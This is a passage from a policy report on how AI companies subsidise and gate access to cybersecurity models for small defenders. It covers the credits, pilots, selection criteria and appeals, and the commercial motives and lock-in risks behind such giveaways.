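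Even after approval, OpenAI leaves the special access off until an administrator turns it on for particular users or projects. A security team can do this in a few minutes, but a town clerk who also looks after the computers may not realise it is necessary, and may conclude from the refusals that the model is useless for security.

### Finding people to do the work

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the fullest account of why some organisations gain little from AI defence. Murphy and Stone call an organisation "trailing-edge" if it depends on old software, has too few security staff and struggles with basic precautions such as installing patches promptly. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security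 training in the past year.

Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect used to be a plausible gamble. Attacks took skilled people, who were scarce, so most weak organisations escaped notice. An attacker who cares only about money will attack when the expected gain, *pG*, is greater than the cost of the attack, *c*, where *p* is the chance of success and *G* is the gain if it succeeds. Suppose an attack on a small clinic has a 5% chance of producing a $20,000 ransom. The expected gain is $1,000, which does not pay for a week of a skilled hacker's time. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $168, the clinic becomes a worthwhile target, even though its security has not changed.

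Murphy and Stone expect AI to help defenders too, but unevenly. Most software is written in one of a fairly small number of programming languages, so a tool that finds flaws in one company's code will work on another's. Trailing-edge organisations benefit indirectly by installing updates from suppliers that use such tools. This benefit has grown because models have become much better at working with existing code since Murphy and Stone wrote. Tools that keep an inventory of machines or detect intruders are harder to spread, because every network is different and someone has to fit the tool to it. A small organisation cannot rely on its suppliers for these jobs, and credits do not pay for fitting the tools.

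Large organisations have these problems too. Murphy and Stone's main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had security engineers and an executive in charge of them. In March 2017 Equifax patched its systems against a flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, but missed one old application. The attack began in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice it. By then the attackers had taken records on about 148 million Americans. Murphy and Stone suggest that an AI inventory tool could have found the forgotten application, though Equifax would still have had to install the tool and act on what it found.

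For businesses without security staff, they recommend that governments subsidise or provide security audits. The Equifax case is a reason to doubt that an audit is enough. Years before the attack, the company's own audit found eight deficiencies in how it handled patches and recommended automated patching and a better inventory, but Equifax did not follow the recommendations. A small utility would have even less capacity to follow such recommendations, so a subsidised auditor would help it more by staying on to make the changes.

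Local governments are also short of security staff. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have only one technology or security employee, who is busy with daily tasks.

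General security skills may not be enough to protect a utility. Axios observes that many providers of essential services also need people who understand their physical systems and could tell an attack on a chlorine pump from a night operator changing its settings.

### Paying when the credits end

An organisation that gets this far will eventually have to pay. In the earlier example, a small model that read a utility's network records cost about $3,650 a year. If the utility counts as part of a local government and the half-price rate applies to its model, it would pay about $1,825 a year until the end of 2028. A private utility or a non-profit would pay the full price as soon as its credits expired. Murphy and Stone warned in 2025 that continual analysis could be expensive. Prices have since fallen so far that the model may soon cost less than either the engineer who maintains the connection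 or the employee who answers the alerts.

Open-source maintainers lose their free Claude subscriptions after six months. Anthropic emails them beforehand, then moves them to the free plan or, if they were paying before, automatically resumes their old plan at the old price. Maintainers who used the subscription for a single thorough search of their code keep the benefit, but those who came to rely on it to check every new contribution have to pay, find another model or go back to checking by hand.

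Temporary credits therefore suit one-off work, such as searching old code or testing a network before an upgrade. They are less suitable for monitoring, because an organisation that stops watching its network loses most of the protection at once. It is risky for a small organisation to build anything permanent on an offer that expires in four months.

### Help through intermediaries

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) acknowledged that many small organisations, including smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities, cannot use its models themselves. The company planned to reach them through intermediaries, such as security vendors, organisations that serve a particular sector and companies that run their clients' security. If this works, a small utility can skip most of the steps above, because the intermediary holds the account, meets the security requirements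 and employs the staff.

The most important of these arrangements so far is a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). MS-ISAC shares warnings about attacks among US state, local, tribal and territorial governments and helps them respond. It serves thousands of public bodies, including utilities, hospitals, schools and police forces. Small public bodies already know MS-ISAC, so it is well placed to tell them about an offer and to vouch for them.

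OpenAI provides the pilot's participants with Daybreak, training and practical help. The Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs MS-ISAC, says the participants will include governments and infrastructure operators that vary in size, region and level of security. They will use the models to find, confirm and rank weaknesses and to help with repairs. The Center will then publish guidance and recommendations for others. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the pilot will last six months.

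Neither organisation has said how many participants there are. Trainers' time limits how many governments they can support. If each trainer can support ten at once, 20 trainers can support 200, a small part of a membership in the thousands. The pilot could still be worthwhile if its guidance lets other governments manage with less help.

OpenAI announced the pilot on the same day as the $1 billion and wants recipients to use that sum within six months. The pilot also lasts six months, so its lessons will arrive at about the time the credits are meant to run out, and close to the date in March when the AWS credits expire. If small governments wait for the guidance, larger organisations may use most of the subsidy first.

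It is also unclear how anyone will judge whether the pilot worked. Participants get a model, training and assistance together, and the last two might improve their security without the model. The Center could test what the model adds by giving some of the governments only training and assistance, then comparing how many weaknesses each group repaired. Without that comparison, a good result would show that the package helps, but not that public bodies should spend money on tokens.

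MS-ISAC has lost much of its federal support. StateScoop reports that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ended its agreement with the Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, in 2025. The Center warned that the cuts would leave state and local governments more exposed to foreign attackers. OpenAI's six-month pilot is timely for MS-ISAC, but it does not replace a permanent budget. The pilot is also for public bodies and infrastructure operators, so a small software company or an independent maintainer needs another source of help.

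OpenAI is also working with commercial intermediaries. Partners in its Daybreak Defense Network have announced more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models. This may be the easiest way for those partners' existing customers to benefit from the models, since the improvement could arrive as an update to a product they already have. But OpenAI describes the products as tools for "enterprise" defenders, and they don't help a utility that buys no security products.

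OpenAI's rules for Daybreak limit what other helpers can do. A contractor may use it to test a utility's systems with the utility's explicit permission. But approved users may not resell Daybreak, share it with outside customers or build it into a service for them. A rural water association that wanted to offer Daybreak monitoring to its members would have to join a separate partner programme. The restriction keeps a gated model away from people OpenAI has not checked, but it also means the kind of organisation that small utilities trust must complete an additional application.

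Open-source projects have their own intermediary, Patch the Planet, which OpenAI set up with the security company Trail of Bits. According to The DropTimes, it combines AI-assisted research, expert review and help with writing and testing patches. This is more useful than credits to a volunteer with ten hours a month, because someone else discards the false reports and does part of the repair. Maintainers apply for it separately from the credits.

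Hospitals may get similar help. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, which shares warnings among healthcare organisations, told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidised access could bring essential security to the "last mile". So far this is a hope, and Weiss did not say how many hospitals it might reach.

### How much of the $1 billion recipients have used

As of early December 2026, three months into the six-month period, there is no public figure for how much of the $1 billion recipients have used. OpenAI has also not published a list of recipients or a breakdown by size or sector.

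OpenAI has reported some results from an earlier, much smaller offer. After the attacks on water systems in the summer of 2026, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access to Daybreak and technical assistance. According to OpenAI, teams used this to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm repairs while the water kept running. This suggests that subsidised access can help utilities when engineers come with it. OpenAI did not say how many utilities took part, how small they were or how much of the $1 million they used.

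The target for the larger sum is ambitious, because using $1 billion in six months means using about $5.5 million a day. When OpenAI made the pledge, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval for Daybreak, including security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. If they alone used the credits, they would have to use an average of $500,000 each. At $50,000 each, it would take 20,000 recipients to use the full sum. If the typical recipient were a small utility that could use only $5,000, it would take 200,000, more than the number of public water systems in the country.

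OpenAI is therefore unlikely to meet its target through small organisations alone. Either much of the $1 billion will go unused by March, or larger organisations and intermediaries will use most of it. Small organisations could still benefit in the second case, if a security vendor uses the credits to protect thousands of them. But the total credits used would not show whether they went to such a vendor or to a regional bank testing its own website. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many recipients have no security staff, how much those recipients and the intermediaries serving them have used, and how many weaknesses they have repaired.

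## How are recipients chosen, and what would make the choice fair?

Suppliers have more applicants than they can help, so they have to choose among them. The result is fair if the help goes to the defenders with the best claim to it. The procedure is fair if applicants can learn the rules in advance, the supplier applies them to everyone alike, and someone can correct mistakes. A supplier could meet only the first standard by picking excellent recipients in secret, or only the second by holding an open lottery that gives most of the credits to companies with no use for them.

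### Four rules for a fair result

A supplier might choose the recipients who protect the most people. Anthropic mostly followed this rule when it enlarged Project Glasswing in June. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, an attack could affect over 100 million people. It applies the same rule on a smaller scale to its free accounts for open-source maintainers. Maintainers can qualify by meeting the thresholds for downloads or dependent projects, or by maintaining a project with a criticality score of at least 0.4 from the Open Source Security Foundation, which rates the importance of projects from 0 to 1.

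When only a few organisations can have a model, this rule gives it to those whose repairs reach the most people. But the numbers are poor measures of benefit. If 100 of the 150 new partners each had 100 million people depending on them, the total would be 10 billion, which exceeds the world's population, so some people would have to be counted more than once. Download counts include downloads by automated systems that fetch a package every time they rebuild a program. The rule also gives equal weight to a person who might lose a photo-sharing account and one who might lose drinking water.

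The priority list for OpenAI's $1 billion, which includes water systems, community banks and non-profits, mostly follows need. Credits worth $5,000 change little at a national bank but may exceed a rural utility's whole security budget, and the utility's customers cannot get their water elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* makes the usual objection that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers". Allocating by need can also reward neglect, because if two similar towns apply and only one has been paying for security, the town that has not paid looks needier.

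OpenAI looked for readiness in choosing recipients for the $10 million in credits it announced in February, seeking teams with a "proven track record" of finding and repairing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI, the first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of software components, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which employ experts in finding flaws. Such companies can start at once and are unlikely to waste the credits. But a track record usually comes from earlier money and staff, so the rule tends to favor teams that have already had support. A supplier can reduce this effect by treating readiness as a minimum standard instead of ranking applicants by it. A volunteer who can review patches for a few hours a month would then qualify, even though Trail of Bits would do the work faster.

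Additionality is the defensive work that would not have happened without a grant. If a bank has already budgeted $50,000 to test its website and OpenAI gives it credits for the same tests, the bank saves $50,000 but nobody is safer. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published criteria test for additionality. OpenAI's form for subsidised credits invites applicants to describe what they protect and how the credits would help, but not what they would do without them. Anthropic's free accounts are open to maintainers who already pay for Claude.

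The best guide to what a grant achieves is how much work it adds beyond what the recipient would have done anyway, but the supplier can't observe this. Applicants have an incentive to say they couldn't otherwise afford the work, and if the supplier favored those applicants, a utility that had set money aside would lose to one that had not. When there are more qualified applicants than credits, a supplier could choose recipients by lottery and later compare how many flaws the winners and losers fixed. The comparison would show which kinds of recipient the credits help most, though not what any one applicant would have done without them.

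The rule can also lead to different choices for credits and for permission to use a model. Apple can pay for its own tokens, so free credits probably add little to its defences, though they may have persuaded some large partners to start sooner. But Apple could not have used Mythos Preview in April without Anthropic's approval, however much it paid. Mosk's comparison suggests that this approval led large firms to find and publish many more flaws. A supplier could therefore give the largest companies early access at full price and keep the credits for defenders who cannot pay.

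### Three categories of defender

The think-tank researchers who set out differential access in 2025 proposed a selection process that combines several of these rules. The model's developer first assesses how much the model could help defenders and how dangerous it would be if misused, then chooses a specific goal. Making open-source software safer is too broad a goal, because almost anyone could contribute. Software developers and the platforms they use are the candidates if the goal is to catch mistakes as code is being written, while security researchers are a better choice for cleaning up old code.

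Next, the developer assesses each candidate's maturity and criticality. Maturity covers the candidate's own security and its ability to adopt AI tools. Criticality is how much other organisations or essential services depend on the candidate. The developer then decides how tightly to restrict the model, and plans the support and technical controls that recipients will need.

These assessments produce three categories. *Keystone defenders*, such as Apple, Microsoft and the large cloud companies, are critical and mature. *Low-maturity critical actors*, such as many operators of power and water systems, are critical but have little capacity to use AI. *Lower-criticality force multipliers*, such as independent researchers and university laboratories, are less critical in themselves but can quickly find flaws in software that others rely on.

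The researchers would serve keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors first. They expect the market to meet some of the keystone defenders' needs, since these companies already have strong reasons to adopt AI, but they worry that attackers may adopt it sooner. Force multipliers have a lower priority. They would also be among the first to lose access if a model became more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

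The researchers want to give priority to operators with low maturity, but they also want every recipient to meet minimum standards for security, legal compliance and the ability to adopt AI, and many of these operators would fail. To address this, they propose working through the companies that make, install and monitor the operators' equipment. They also suggest looking first for mistakes in how operators have set up their systems, which were the main problem in all five of the attacks on infrastructure that they compared. At Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company that hackers attacked in 2021, for example, a remote connection lacked a second login check.

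An organisation with low maturity and low criticality, such as a small accounting firm, fits none of the categories. It would have to wait for the model's general release or rely on its suppliers to become safer.

### One grant, three applicants

Suppose a security vendor, the two maintainers of a code library and a small water utility compete for one $50,000 grant. The figures and ratings in the table are invented.

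| Applicant | People protected | Need | Chance of using the grant well | Share of the work it would have paid for anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vendor | 1,000,000 | Low | 90% | 80% |
| Code library | 1,500,000 | Medium | 40% | 10% |
| Water utility | 3,000 | High | 20% | 20% |

Each rule gives a different order:

- Most people protected: library, vendor, utility.
- Greatest need: utility, library, vendor.
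- Readiness: vendor, library, utility.
- Additionality: library, utility, vendor.

The utility comes second on additionality because, in this example, its insurer already makes it pay for a yearly inspection.

A supplier could combine three of the rules. Let *n* be the number of people protected, *q* the chance of using the grant well and *d* the share of the work that the applicant would have paid for anyway. If protection rises in proportion to the work done, the expected number of people who are safer because of the grant is:

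*A* = *nq*(1 − *d*)

The library scores 540,000, the vendor 180,000 and the utility 480. But the vendor would score higher than the library if it would otherwise have paid for less than 40% of the work itself, and only the vendor knows how much it would have paid for.

The utility can't win under this formula. Even if it were certain to use the grant well and would have paid for none of the work without it, it would score only 3,000. To put it ahead of the library, the supplier would have to give each of the utility's customers more than 1,100 times the weight of a person who depends on the library. It would be simpler to reserve part of the money for small utilities and use the formula to compare them with one another. The formula can't be used to set the size of that reserve, which is a judgement about need.

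### Aspen Digital's five questions

Whichever rule a supplier follows, applicants can check its decisions only if it publishes how it makes them. Aspen Digital, part of the non-profit Aspen Institute, has published a proposal for doing this, written by four employees of the internet provider Comcast. They model it on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the software's maker time to fix it before making it public.

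The four argue that no single company knows what equipment every industry uses, so selection by private companies will leave gaps. They add that when the criteria are secret, organisations have to guess whether they were excluded because of "risk, relevance, or relationships". Comcast may itself want early access to such models, but a small utility would have the same complaint.

Their proposal sets out five questions that a public framework should answer. The table compares them with what Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

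| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Detailed conditions for its verification programme; broad aims for Glasswing | Four broad factors for access; priority groups for credits |
| What are the expectations of participants? | Secure accounts, authorised work and, by default, data retention | Secure accounts and authorised work |
| How is access sequenced and scaled? | Three tiers, with target decision times for two; priorities but no dates for later Glasswing rounds | Two tiers and a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber; no target decision times |
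| Who convenes and coordinates? | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier | OpenAI |
| Who defines the rules? | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the fullest account of who is eligible. The program lets approved users work with Mythos 5.2 and other models with fewer refusals. Organisations and individuals can apply for its lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers tasks such as investigating intrusions and confirming flaws. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they use a second login check and replace their access keys at least weekly. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

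Red Team Access is for staging attacks on systems with the owner's permission. It is open only to organisations and requires more evidence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show proof of recent work. Anthropic aims to make these decisions within two weeks, although high demand has slowed them.

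A software library maintained by two people could probably meet the conditions for Defense Access. But approval doesn't include credits, and applicants need a paid plan or an account with billing. Anthropic and OpenAI publish less about who gets financial support than about who gets access, except for Anthropic's free accounts for maintainers and OpenAI's half-price rate for governments.

OpenAI's conditions for access are vaguer than Anthropic's. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, but it does not explain how it weighs these factors. It does warn that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access, so large customers should not be able to gain an unfair advantage by paying to bypass the checks.

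The Comcast paper proposes that participants share what they learn with other defenders. Glasswing partners already share information and best practices, but neither company makes this a published condition for ordinary approved users. The paper also proposes that suppliers set out the penalties for misuse in advance. Anthropic bans extortion, the mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier. If it sees activity that violates its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion", so users don't know which penalty to expect.

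Each company writes its own rules and judges applicants by them, except that the US government helps Anthropic review applications for its highest tier, which is for teams that test systems such as power grids. One suggestion is that existing public bodies, including the committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security, could bring the parties together.

### Refusals and appeals

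If Anthropic rejects an applicant, they can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Anthropic doesn't promise to give reasons, and it describes no way to appeal the programme's decisions. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may consult identity records to review an appeal, but doesn't connect this with the cyber programme.

OpenAI offers refused applicants less recourse. It says that its support staff cannot overturn a refusal or give details of the checks behind it, and that applicants can try again only if the verification page offers another attempt. This is still an improvement on what a user reports in a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The user quotes an earlier reply from support that the scheme allowed neither retries nor appeals. The user had tried four or five times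 because the page kept offering another attempt.

On appeal, someone else considers whether the first decision was wrong, whereas a new application goes through the supplier's usual checks. Suppliers do make mistakes. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, withdrew Daybreak Blue from the individual users affected and apologised. Those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. A volunteer halfway through repairing a flaw could have lost the tool despite doing nothing wrong.

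### Is Glasswing a club?

Some critics object to Glasswing's structure as well as its lack of published criteria. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) describes it as a club in which Anthropic finds flaws, coordinates their disclosure and decides who may use the model. Bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, divide the work among independent parties. A researcher finds the flaw, a platform sorts the reports and the software's maker repairs it. A researcher who has a dispute with one platform can use another, but in April an organisation that Anthropic left out could not get Mythos Preview elsewhere.

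The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, nevertheless thinks the club made sense at first, because a company such as Apple can check patches for its own operating system better than any outsider. In tests the group cites by Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, about 20% of even the best AI system's patches were wrong despite passing every automatic check. The group expects the club to become untenable once many others have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

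Anthropic has since widened access somewhat by letting independent researchers apply to use Mythos 5.2. But it still combines the three roles and chooses who receives the Glasswing credits.

Other critics focus on the concentration of power. Singh warns in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'* that the consortium could break antitrust law, and calls for regulators to oversee it. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, favors coordination but objects to any arrangement in which one company or country can decide "who gets to defend themselves and when".

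Anthropic's best defence of how it chose recipients is that it had to act quickly. In June it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Months of public consultation would have used up much of that head start. In a later post, the Internet Governance Project argues that a government gatekeeper would be even slower. It points to a federal system for sharing warnings about attacks, in which the number of participants has fallen by 65% since 2020.

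This is a reasonable argument against having officials approve every partner, but not against publishing criteria. Anthropic now publishes detailed conditions for its verification programme and still aims to decide on lowest-tier applications within two days. Writing the rules takes time, but a supplier has to do most of that work only once.

Keeping unpatched flaws secret is also justified, because attackers could exploit them. Aspen Digital allows for this by proposing openness only about the selection process. Without revealing any flaws, Anthropic could publish how many utilities it considered for Glasswing, how many it accepted and its main reasons for excluding the rest.

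The danger of approving an attacker is harder to manage. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a gated model and 100 of them are attackers. The supplier's check catches 95% of the attackers but also refuses 5% of the honest applicants. It approves five attackers and refuses 590 people, of whom 495 are honest. About five in six refusals are mistakes, even though the check is fairly accurate. But if the supplier explained exactly why each person failed, the 95 attackers it caught would know what to change.

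A second reviewer could reconsider refusals without revealing how the check works. If every refused applicant appealed, and the second review were independent of the first and equally accurate, about 470 more honest applicants would get access, along with about five more attackers. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for Defense Access but not for a model that can attack power grids.

None of this justifies secrecy about who gets credits for models that anyone can buy. An attacker gains nothing if OpenAI tells a utility that it was turned down because it had too few staff to use the credits, or because the money had run out.

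## What do suppliers gain by giving compute away?

A supplier that gives free compute to a bank and turns down a utility may expect the bank to fix more flaws, or may hope the bank will become a customer. Suppliers have several possible commercial reasons for such gifts, some much better supported by evidence than others. Credits cost a supplier far less than their face value, so even a modest gain can cover that cost.

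### What $50,000 in credits costs the supplier

Recipients spend credits at the list price of tokens, but the supplier pays only what it costs to produce the tokens they use. If *F* is the face value of the credits, *u* the share that the recipient uses before they expire and *m* the supplier's profit margin on tokens, the cost is:

*C* = *Fu*(1 − *m*)

At an 80% margin, a fully used $50,000 grant costs the supplier $10,000. If a water utility uses only $5,000 of the grant, it costs the supplier $1,000.

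Anthropic's accounts suggest that a margin of 80% is realistic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion in costs for serving tokens to customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The true margin is somewhat lower because, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains, Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies as revenue and records the clouds' share as a separate expense. Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, but it would have spent that whether or not it gave credits away.

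At an 80% margin, the $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing would cost Anthropic $20 million, or about five hours of its revenue. OpenAI's $1 billion would cost $200 million at the same margin. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a think-tank proposal for securing American software with AI, also pointed out that supplying AI costs companies less than the price they charge when it called for them to provide defenders with $1 billion a year in free or cheap AI.

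The supplier also sets the price used to value its gift. Anthropic has cut the price of its gated model by about two-thirds since April, so tokens worth $100 million then would be worth $32 million now.

The cost also depends on how busy the supplier's chips are. Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it must pay much of that even if its customers use little. Running a defender's requests on chips that would otherwise sit idle adds almost nothing to the bill. But if every chip is busy, a free request displaces a paid one, and the supplier loses the full price of the paid request.

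| A $50,000 grant | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|
| Fully used, on chips that would have been idle | Close to zero |
| One-tenth used, 80% margin | $1,000 |
| Fully used, 80% margin | $10,000 |
| Fully used, 50% margin | $25,000 |
| Fully used, in place of paying customers | $50,000 |

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes a shortage in late 2023, when AI developers waited months to rent chips. A supplier could avoid much of the cost of giving compute away by running free searches of old code at night, when paying customers use less compute, but network monitoring has to run all the time.

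### Customers who stay after the credits expire

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. A recipient that builds a model into its security work and keeps using it after its credits run out therefore becomes a paying customer with little further selling. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers now spend roughly nine times what they spent a year earlier. That figure covers all customers in a year of exceptional growth. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many recipients of defensive credits go on to pay.

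Suppose a bank receives $50,000 in credits, which cost the supplier $10,000 to provide, and then spends $50,000 a year of its own money. The supplier earns $40,000 a year above the cost of the tokens. If one bank in four does this, the supplier's earnings from that bank cover the cost of all four grants within a year.

A water utility that pays $3,650 a year for monitoring brings in $2,920 above cost at the same margin. A week of an engineer's time at $75 an hour would use that up. Small customers matter to Anthropic as a group but not individually. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers bring in 74% of its revenue and about 40 million smaller ones bring in the rest. A supplier that cared only about sales would give small utilities credits, which cost it little, and send its engineers to banks.

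OpenAI's AWS offer fits this motive. The announcement presents the credits as a way to help teams get started with Daybreak, alongside news about buying ChatGPT Enterprise and building AI agents through AWS. This shows that OpenAI hopes to sell more, but not that it prefers applicants who will buy more.

### Microsoft's free upgrades for US agencies

The closest precedent is an offer Microsoft made to the US government in 2021. In 2024 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of the offer, based on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on it.

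In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, Russian hackers stole data from several federal agencies, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. Many federal employees had Microsoft's G3 licence, which lacked security features that might have revealed the intrusion. The G5 licence had those features but cost nearly 60% more. At a hearing in February 2021, a member of Congress asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether security was a profit center. Smith replied that apart from its philanthropy, "everything that we do is designed to generate a return".

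The White House wanted Microsoft to include the advanced G5 features in the government's existing licences. Microsoft would not give them away permanently, but in August 2021 it pledged $150 million in technical services, and it let agencies use the features free for up to a year, with consultants to install them. The consultants mattered because few agencies had taken up an earlier free trial of a single tool.

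Former salespeople told ProPublica that the aim was to establish the upgrades so well that agencies would pay to keep them. One vice-president asked his staff to forecast which customers would pay for the G5 after the offer ended. The sales teams also expected the upgrades to increase the government's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, at the expense of AWS. They encouraged agencies to save money by dropping competing security products, a tactic known inside the company as "take-out".

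According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for the G5 when it renewed in 2022 or 2023. Two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, said they lost federal business.

The offer could pay for itself quickly. If a G3 licence cost $100 a year, a G5 would cost about $160, so Microsoft would give up $60 per employee in the free year. If the agency kept the G5, Microsoft would recover that $60 in the first paid year and earn another $60 every year after that. The consultants would add to Microsoft's costs, and extra Azure use would add to its income.

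Several lawyers told ProPublica that the agencies should not have accepted Microsoft's free upgrades. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government purchasing, said the free services let agencies bypass competition and tied them to Microsoft for later purchases. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought the upgrades might break a rule against gifts from contractors, although he knew of no earlier case that applied the rule this way. Christopher Sagers, an antitrust professor, said Microsoft might have illegally excluded competitors.

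Microsoft replied that its "sole goal" was to answer an urgent request from the government. Its head of federal security, Steve Faehl, said that agencies had no obligation to buy the licences, could use other vendors, and kept the upgrades because they worked well. He described the free licences as a 100% discount of a kind that companies often give. Microsoft initially said that the White House had reviewed the offer for antitrust problems. Tim Wu, the presidential adviser it had spoken to, denied approving anything, and Microsoft withdrew the claim. The Defense Department said that it had tested several vendors' products and that the upgrade was crucial to its security goals.

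Most of ProPublica's sources were anonymous, and one who gave his name now works for Trellix. But several people described the same plan, and the agencies' later payments are consistent with it. Microsoft's defence may also be true, since the same upgrade can protect an agency and commit it to years of higher fees. In 2024 Microsoft similarly offered rural hospitals the private-sector equivalent of the G5 free for one year.

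### How hard is it to leave?

Customers seldom change cloud companies. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1% of them switch or use several clouds, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. One technical reason is that software built for one cloud often needs rewriting to work on another. There are also commercial reasons, such as fees for moving data out and discounts for committed spending. Under a committed spend agreement, according to a CMA definition quoted by Kaur, a customer promises to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a percentage discount.

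These commitments can also affect where a defender buys its AI. Amazon (2026) charges the same for OpenAI's models on Bedrock as OpenAI does, and counts the spending towards a customer's AWS commitment. Suppose a bank has promised to spend $10 million with AWS this year but needs only $9 million of its services. It could spend the remaining $1 million, which it owes anyway, on OpenAI's models through Bedrock, whereas buying them directly from OpenAI would cost it another $1 million. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, says generally in its *Cloud services market study final report* that discounts tied to such commitments save customers money but can push them towards using a single cloud.

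In July 2025 the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the authority consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules on them. According to the law firm Travers Smith, the CMA had provisionally estimated that better competition could save UK customers more than £400 million a year. But in March 2026 the CMA settled for voluntary commitments on exit fees and on making clouds work together. It also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, but not Amazon, Tech Policy Press reports. AWS then promised UK customers "reasonable assistance" with switching and credits for the cost of moving their data, according to The Stack.

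Mills & Reeve's summary does not mention free credits among the causes of lock-in, so the CMA's findings suggest only by analogy that credits could lock customers in. Exit fees would hardly matter to a utility that sends its network records to a model and keeps the originals. It would have more trouble replacing the software that connects the model to its network. If the model is gated, the utility would also have to apply again when it switches, because approval from OpenAI does not carry over to Anthropic.

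Customers can leave a model company more easily than federal agencies could leave Microsoft. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or end the contract with little or no notice. Four-month credits therefore create little lock-in by themselves. Anthropic regards customers' freedom to leave as a business risk and has been offering cheaper tokens to companies that commit to spending a minimum amount over several years. Credits could create more lock-in if a recipient made such a commitment when the credits ran out.

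### Data, goodwill and early access for vendors

Suppliers might also want records of defenders' work, because examples of real flaws and repairs would be useful for training models. Amazon said in August that it had designed its Bedrock service for OpenAI's cyber models so that nobody could see customers' requests or the answers, and that customers did not have to share data with OpenAI. This is evidence against that motive on Bedrock. Anthropic keeps data from its verified cyber users by default, but such records can also help a supplier detect misuse. Keeping them can also put customers off, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

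Without reading anyone's requests, a supplier can see which customers use the most tokens and which come back, and its engineers hear what goes wrong. It can also advertise the results, such as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox.

Goodwill with governments is harder to measure. Microsoft made its 2021 offer when Congress was criticising its security, and its salespeople mentioned the White House when they approached agencies. IFP suggested that the US government reward AI companies for helping defenders, for example by speeding up approval of their data centres. Such a reward could be worth far more than the credits cost. There is no public evidence that any regulator has treated Anthropic or OpenAI more gently because of their credits. Microsoft's experience also suggests that goodwill fades. According to ProPublica, the White House later distanced itself from the offer, and President Biden dealt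 with its after-effects in an executive order.

Suppliers influence which security vendors get strong models first. OpenAI approves the vendors that build products on its cyber models, and it gave some of its early credits to security companies. Suppose two vendors sell similar code scanners and one gets a new model three months before the other. Its scanner finds more flaws in demonstrations, and it wins several three-year contracts. By the time the second vendor gets the model, those customers are no longer looking for a scanner.

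The suppliers also sell security tools. Anthropic has a code scanner, and AWS has Continuum, which looks for flaws in customers' code. AWS's security teams were already using OpenAI's cyber models when these became available on Bedrock in August. A supplier may therefore be deciding when its competitors get the model they need. IFP wanted vendors to be eligible for free AI whether or not they had received its proposed start-up grants, so that the first grant winners would not take over the market.

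### Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock

AWS now delivers OpenAI's Daybreak models through Bedrock, but OpenAI still chooses who can use them. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) states that users must enrol in OpenAI's access scheme before they can run the models there.

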